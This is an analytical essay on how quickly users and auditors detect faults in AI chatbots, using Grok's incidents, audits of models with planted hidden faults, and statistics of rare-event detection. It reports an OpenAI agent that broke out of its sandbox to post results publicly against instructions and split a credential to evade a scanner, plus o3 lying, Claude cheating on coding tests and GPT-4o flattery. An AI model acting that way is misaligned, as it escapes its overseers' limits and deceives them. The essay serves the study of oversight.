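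Planting a fault can also damage the model in ways that distort the results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two published sets of models and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation or produced unnatural reasoning. In one set of 19 models, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to audit with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. The damage may therefore have made the tool seem less effective than it would be on an undamaged model. However, training on synthetic documents left traces of the planted subject in the models' activations even when they were processing unrelated web pages, which would make an auditor's work easier.

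The auditors in all these studies knew they were looking for something. The AuditBench agent had instructions to find a planted behaviour, and Bowman knew that some of his five models might be saboteurs. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers told two automated auditors to look for a bias in favour of something, without saying what. Users can send a popular chatbot more questions in an hour than any of these auditors asked, but most users aren't investigating anything. One of the hidden biases in *Distill to Detect* was a preference for Fanta, and someone who asks a chatbot what to drink at a picnic and is told Fanta has no particular reason to ask again.

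## What a short detection time does and does not imply

### The case for learning from deployment

On 8 July 2025, soon after switching off @grok's text replies, xAI credited X's millions of users with helping it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". The statement, which CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reproduces, presented that day's failure as one that better training could fix. By the end of the week xAI was blaming instructions and code, so by its own account the failure had little to do with training.

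Users caught Grok praising Hitler within a day, and they would plausibly catch a fault in a model's weights just as quickly if it produced equally bad answers. Millions of people ask a popular chatbot more varied questions than any team of testers could think of. Some of them notice bad answers and complain, and the developer corrects the fault and applies the lesson to the next model. Users see only the answers, so they don't need to know whether a bad one came from the prompt or the weights.

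OpenAI's release policy rests on a similar argument. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump, and held back its early model GPT-2 out of caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, which it calls iterative deployment. It warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

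OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides a good example of the policy at work. OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) and then submitted the results to a public GitHub page, because the benchmark's instructions called for that. In another task, a scanner blocked a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later. OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught neither behavior. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

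This is better evidence than xAI's, since the persistence probably came from training. But the observers were staff who could read the model's logs, and in the credential case the model had openly explained what it was doing. OpenAI then tested the monitor by replaying situations where the model had already misbehaved, so the test can't show how well the monitor catches new kinds of misbehaviour. The company published this account on 20 July 2026, after one of its agents entered Australia's Medicare portal but before its security team documented the access. It isn't clear whether the new safeguards covered that agent.

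In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, lists faults that worried him in 2025, such as o3's lying and Claude Sonnet 3.7's habitual cheating on programming tests. He reports that simple interventions worked well against such problems. After Anthropic added some targeted training data, harmful behaviour by its models acting as agents fell to essentially zero in its tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. His list also includes "MechaHitler", which fits badly if xAI was right about the cause, but the other examples do show developers correcting faults in the weights. Leike concedes that this work depends on people being able to read and understand what models produce, and he doesn't expect that to last.

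### When nobody sees what goes wrong

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes the same cycle in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), in which engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth thinks humanity would probably survive advanced AI if this cycle worked, so he is most concerned with how it could fail, especially at the "see what goes wrong" step.

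One of Wentworth's examples is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and the programs fail silently. Wentworth believes that training on human ratings similarly removes the problems raters notice and leaves, or even rewards, the ones they overlook. GPT-4o's flattery partly fits this description, because users' ratings had encouraged it, but other users recognised it within days, so a fault that raters miss can still be obvious to other people.

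Wentworth also worries about harms that nobody thinks to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of an engine would have revealed what the lead did to people over decades. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that precautions may work on one model and stop working on the next, so a developer that waits for visible damage while capabilities grow exponentially will react too late.

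In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms replies to Wentworth by comparing testing an AI to testing a student's algebra. A correct answer doesn't prove that the student understands, since they could be cheating or using a few memorised tricks, but harder questions and closer supervision make those explanations less likely. Harms sees no reason why the same kind of evidence couldn't accumulate about an AI. He disputes Wentworth's certainty more than his pessimism, since Harms's own rough estimate of the chance of success is only about 11%.

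A critic commenting on Harms's essay replies that people who measure a proxy are usually wrong about what they can learn from it, but accepts that market feedback can work if a reasonable share of customers can recognise problems. Customers could recognise the problem with the Hitler replies, but probably not a slight political slant.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already given a better answer to Wentworth's argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the further claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can plant faults in models and practise finding them, as the audit experiments did, without waiting for users to complain. This weakens Wentworth's conclusion, but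 it doesn't support the inference from Grok, because the learning comes from deliberate searches, not public use.

Those searches would get harder if models began to resist them. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests that the best news so far may be the lack of significant scheming, because it lets developers use models to monitor other models. He adds that if models started scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

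### A formula for detection time

A small model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a chatbot produces N outputs an hour, a share p of them show a fault, and each of those has a chance q that somebody recognises the fault and reports it. Reports then arrive at an average rate of N × p × q an hour, and

expected time to the first report = 1 / (N × p × q) hours.

The table uses N = 10,000, a little below the rate Mei and colleagues measured for @grok in late 2025. The values of p and q are illustrative.

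| Kind of fault | p | q | Expected time to first report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent and conspicuous | 5% | 1% | 12 minutes |
| Frequent but hard to recognise | 5% | 1 in a million | 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks |
| Rare but conspicuous | 1 in a million | 1% | 10,000 hours, or 14 months |
| Impossible to recognise from an output | Any | 0 | Never |
| Dependent on a trigger that hasn't occurred | 0 | Any | Never, until the trigger occurs |

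The formula gives the same detection time whether the fault is in the weights or the prompt. If a fault shows in 5% of outputs and people report it 1% of the time, it takes 12 minutes to find in either case. So the optimists are right that users don't need to know the cause to detect a fault.

But the location of a fault can affect p and q. A new prompt line applies to every request as soon as it goes live, and users can compare today's answers with yesterday's. A fault in the weights has usually survived weeks of testing, during which the developer removed the faults that testers found easiest to recognise, so the remaining faults tend to have a lower p or q. The May edit to Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's review, so nobody had screened it this way.

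The May incident gives a rough idea of realistic values. If 5% of @grok's replies had been affected and 1% of those had led to a report, the first report should have come within minutes. The earliest report with a known time came 7 hours and 14 minutes after the change. If N was 10,000 and 1% of replies were bad, that delay, taken at face value, implies that only about one in 700 bad replies led to a report. This suggests that q may be very small even when the fault is as obvious as a paragraph about farm murders under a photograph of a puppy, though earlier complaints may well have gone unrecorded and a single incident can't pin down a rate.

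Readers are probably much less likely to notice a fault when the answer is on topic. Bobek and colleagues classified 36.6% of requests to Grok as requests for information and 17.8% as attempts to verify a claim, so more than half came from people who didn't know the answer or weren't sure of it. *Fact-check?* cites a comparison on 188 posts in which professional fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, and Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. If professionals disagree about two posts in five, a reader will rarely be able to tell from one verdict that something is wrong with the model.

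Some faults even please the people they affect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI model could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than usual for these conversations. It was also higher than usual where a user's beliefs seemed to have actually become distorted, but well below usual where the user's value judgments or actions had. People may notice that they have acted on bad advice, but someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it, so a developer who relied on ratings would count that conversation as a success.

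The formula also assumes that every faulty output is equally likely to reach someone who will report it. Global Witness's test with invented personas suggests otherwise, since Grok offered climate conspiracy theories to a persona that seemed likely to welcome them. In such a case, q depends on whether the people who receive a conspiracy theory would recognise it as one, not on whether the average user would, and it could be close to zero.

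### Faults missing from the record

Even an accurate list of detection times would be misleading, because it can include only faults that somebody has found. Suppose a chatbot is released with ten faults, and users find four within a day. The other six take 400 days to find on average, and each has the same chance of being found every day.

After 30 days, the chance that someone has found any particular slow fault is 1 − e^(−30/400), or about 7%, so the expected number of known slow faults is about 0.4 out of six. The chance that none of the six is known is 64%. Someone who reviewed the record then would typically see only the four fast faults and would conclude that users find faults within a day. The average detection time in the record would be around two days, whereas the true average for all ten faults is about 240 days.

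Even after a year, only about 3.6 of the six slow faults would be known. Developers often replace a model sooner than that, and a fault that nobody noticed may disappear with the old model or carry over to the new one.

Detection times can also look short because people date the start of a fault too late. During the July incident, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this wasn't new (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). The phrase has innocent uses, so the count proves little by itself. But if some of the earlier uses were antisemitic, a milder form of the fault had gone unreported before the code update, and xAI's figure of 16 hours covers only the most blatant stage.

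Experiments with planted faults count the faults that auditors miss as well as those they find. In AuditBench, nearly two-thirds of the audits failed when the agent could only chat with the models.

### What silence rules out

Many people would also be reassured by an absence of complaints. If millions of people have used a model and nobody has reported a certain behaviour, it seems fair to assume the behaviour is very rare.

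If an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because an event with rate r fails to occur in n trials with probability (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is close to 3/n. So if a reviewer checks 10,000 answers and finds none that praise Hitler, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. But a chatbot that produces 10,000 answers an hour could still praise Hitler about three times an hour.

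The rule works only if the reviewer would recognise the event whenever it occurred. If each occurrence has only a chance q of being recognised and reported, the absence of reports puts a bound on r × q instead of r. The bound on r is then 3/(nq), and there is no bound if q is zero. At 10,000 outputs an hour, a month gives about 7.2 million trials, so if q is one in a million, a month without reports is consistent with a fault in roughly 40% of all outputs.

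The trials must also resemble the cases that matter. If Dubiński and colleagues had asked their fish-recipe model more of the standard test questions, they would have lowered the upper bound on its failure rate for those questions but learned nothing about how it answers people on fishing trips.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to have been seen

Developers who know what behaviour they are looking for can do better than the rule of three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. A test usually records only whether a question produced the bad behaviour, but this method estimates how likely each question was to produce it, which the paper calls the elicitation probability. Two questions can both get a refusal even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful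 answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

If p is the probability that the worst question expected among n will elicit a failure, then −log p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000, which gives a probability of about 1.7%. A failure that looked negligible in a test of 100 questions would then be fairly easy to produce with the worst of 100,000.

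Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in each test. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the worst question's chance of producing a specific harmful answer were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate would give a developer false confidence.

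Direct sampling is impractical for rare behaviours, because N samples contain only about N × p examples of a behaviour with probability p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a newer method, which samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for how much more likely that version was to produce each answer. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. If 500 ordinary samples were all harmless, the rule of three would only put the rate below 0.6%.

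Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into stages. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts and repeat, then multiply the probabilities of the stages. Four stages that each keep a tenth of the prompts would reach a one-in-10,000 event. The method needs no access to the weights, and they used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they measured only endless and repetitive answers, and another model's vocabulary determined which prompts they used. They therefore caution that the probabilities aren't estimates of what happens in deployment.

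All three methods deal with a small p. Researchers defined each behaviour in advance and had a computer check for it, so they could recognise nearly every occurrence. None of the methods would find a behaviour that nobody had thought to define. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than their samples, with questions drawn from the same source. A trigger that first appears after release would break the assumption that the questions come from the same source.

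### How far a fast detection should change a belief

The formula and the selection effect suggest that Grok's record is weak evidence about hidden faults in the weights, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how weak it is.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people would find hidden weight-level faults quickly, and then learns that users found a conspicuous prompt-level fault within hours. The probability of that quick discovery might be 95% if hidden faults are also found quickly and 90% if they aren't, because a chatbot that praises Hitler in public is easy to notice either way. The person's estimate then rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

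A second incident like the first would raise it to about 53%. Reaching 90% would take 41 such incidents, all independent, but incidents at one company with the same audience are not independent.

The two probabilities differ only because some causes of fast detection would also help people find hidden faults. These include a large audience, curious journalists and a developer that responds to complaints. Someone who thinks these shared causes matter more could put the second probability at 60% instead of 90%, and would end up with a belief of 61%. But that would mean that, in a world where hidden faults stay hidden, a public chatbot that praised Hitler would have a 40% chance of going unnoticed that day, which is hard to believe.

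Evidence about hidden faults would change the belief much more. If a team found a concealed objective quickly, and that result was four times as likely if such faults are easy to find as if they are hard to find, the same 50% would rise to 80%.

### Where the inference does hold

Grok's record suggests that users of a popular chatbot will probably find a fault in the weights within days if it appears often under ordinary prompts and an ordinary reader can recognise it from one answer. GPT-4o's flattery was such a fault, at least in its extreme form.

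The prediction of fast detection doesn't depend much on answers being public. Suppose each reader of a bad answer has a 0.1% chance of reporting it. The median @grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions, so if each were a separate reader, a typical bad reply would have about a 4% chance of being reported. A bad answer in a private chat, with only one reader, would have a 0.1% chance. If a fault affected 5% of 10,000 hourly outputs, the expected detection time would be about three minutes for public replies and two hours for private chats, which is still fast.

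The size of the audience matters much more for rarer faults. If the fault appears in one output in a million, the same calculation gives a detection time of about three months for public replies and more than 11 years for private ones. A developer can shorten that time by having monitors read more of the outputs, provided it has told them what to look for.
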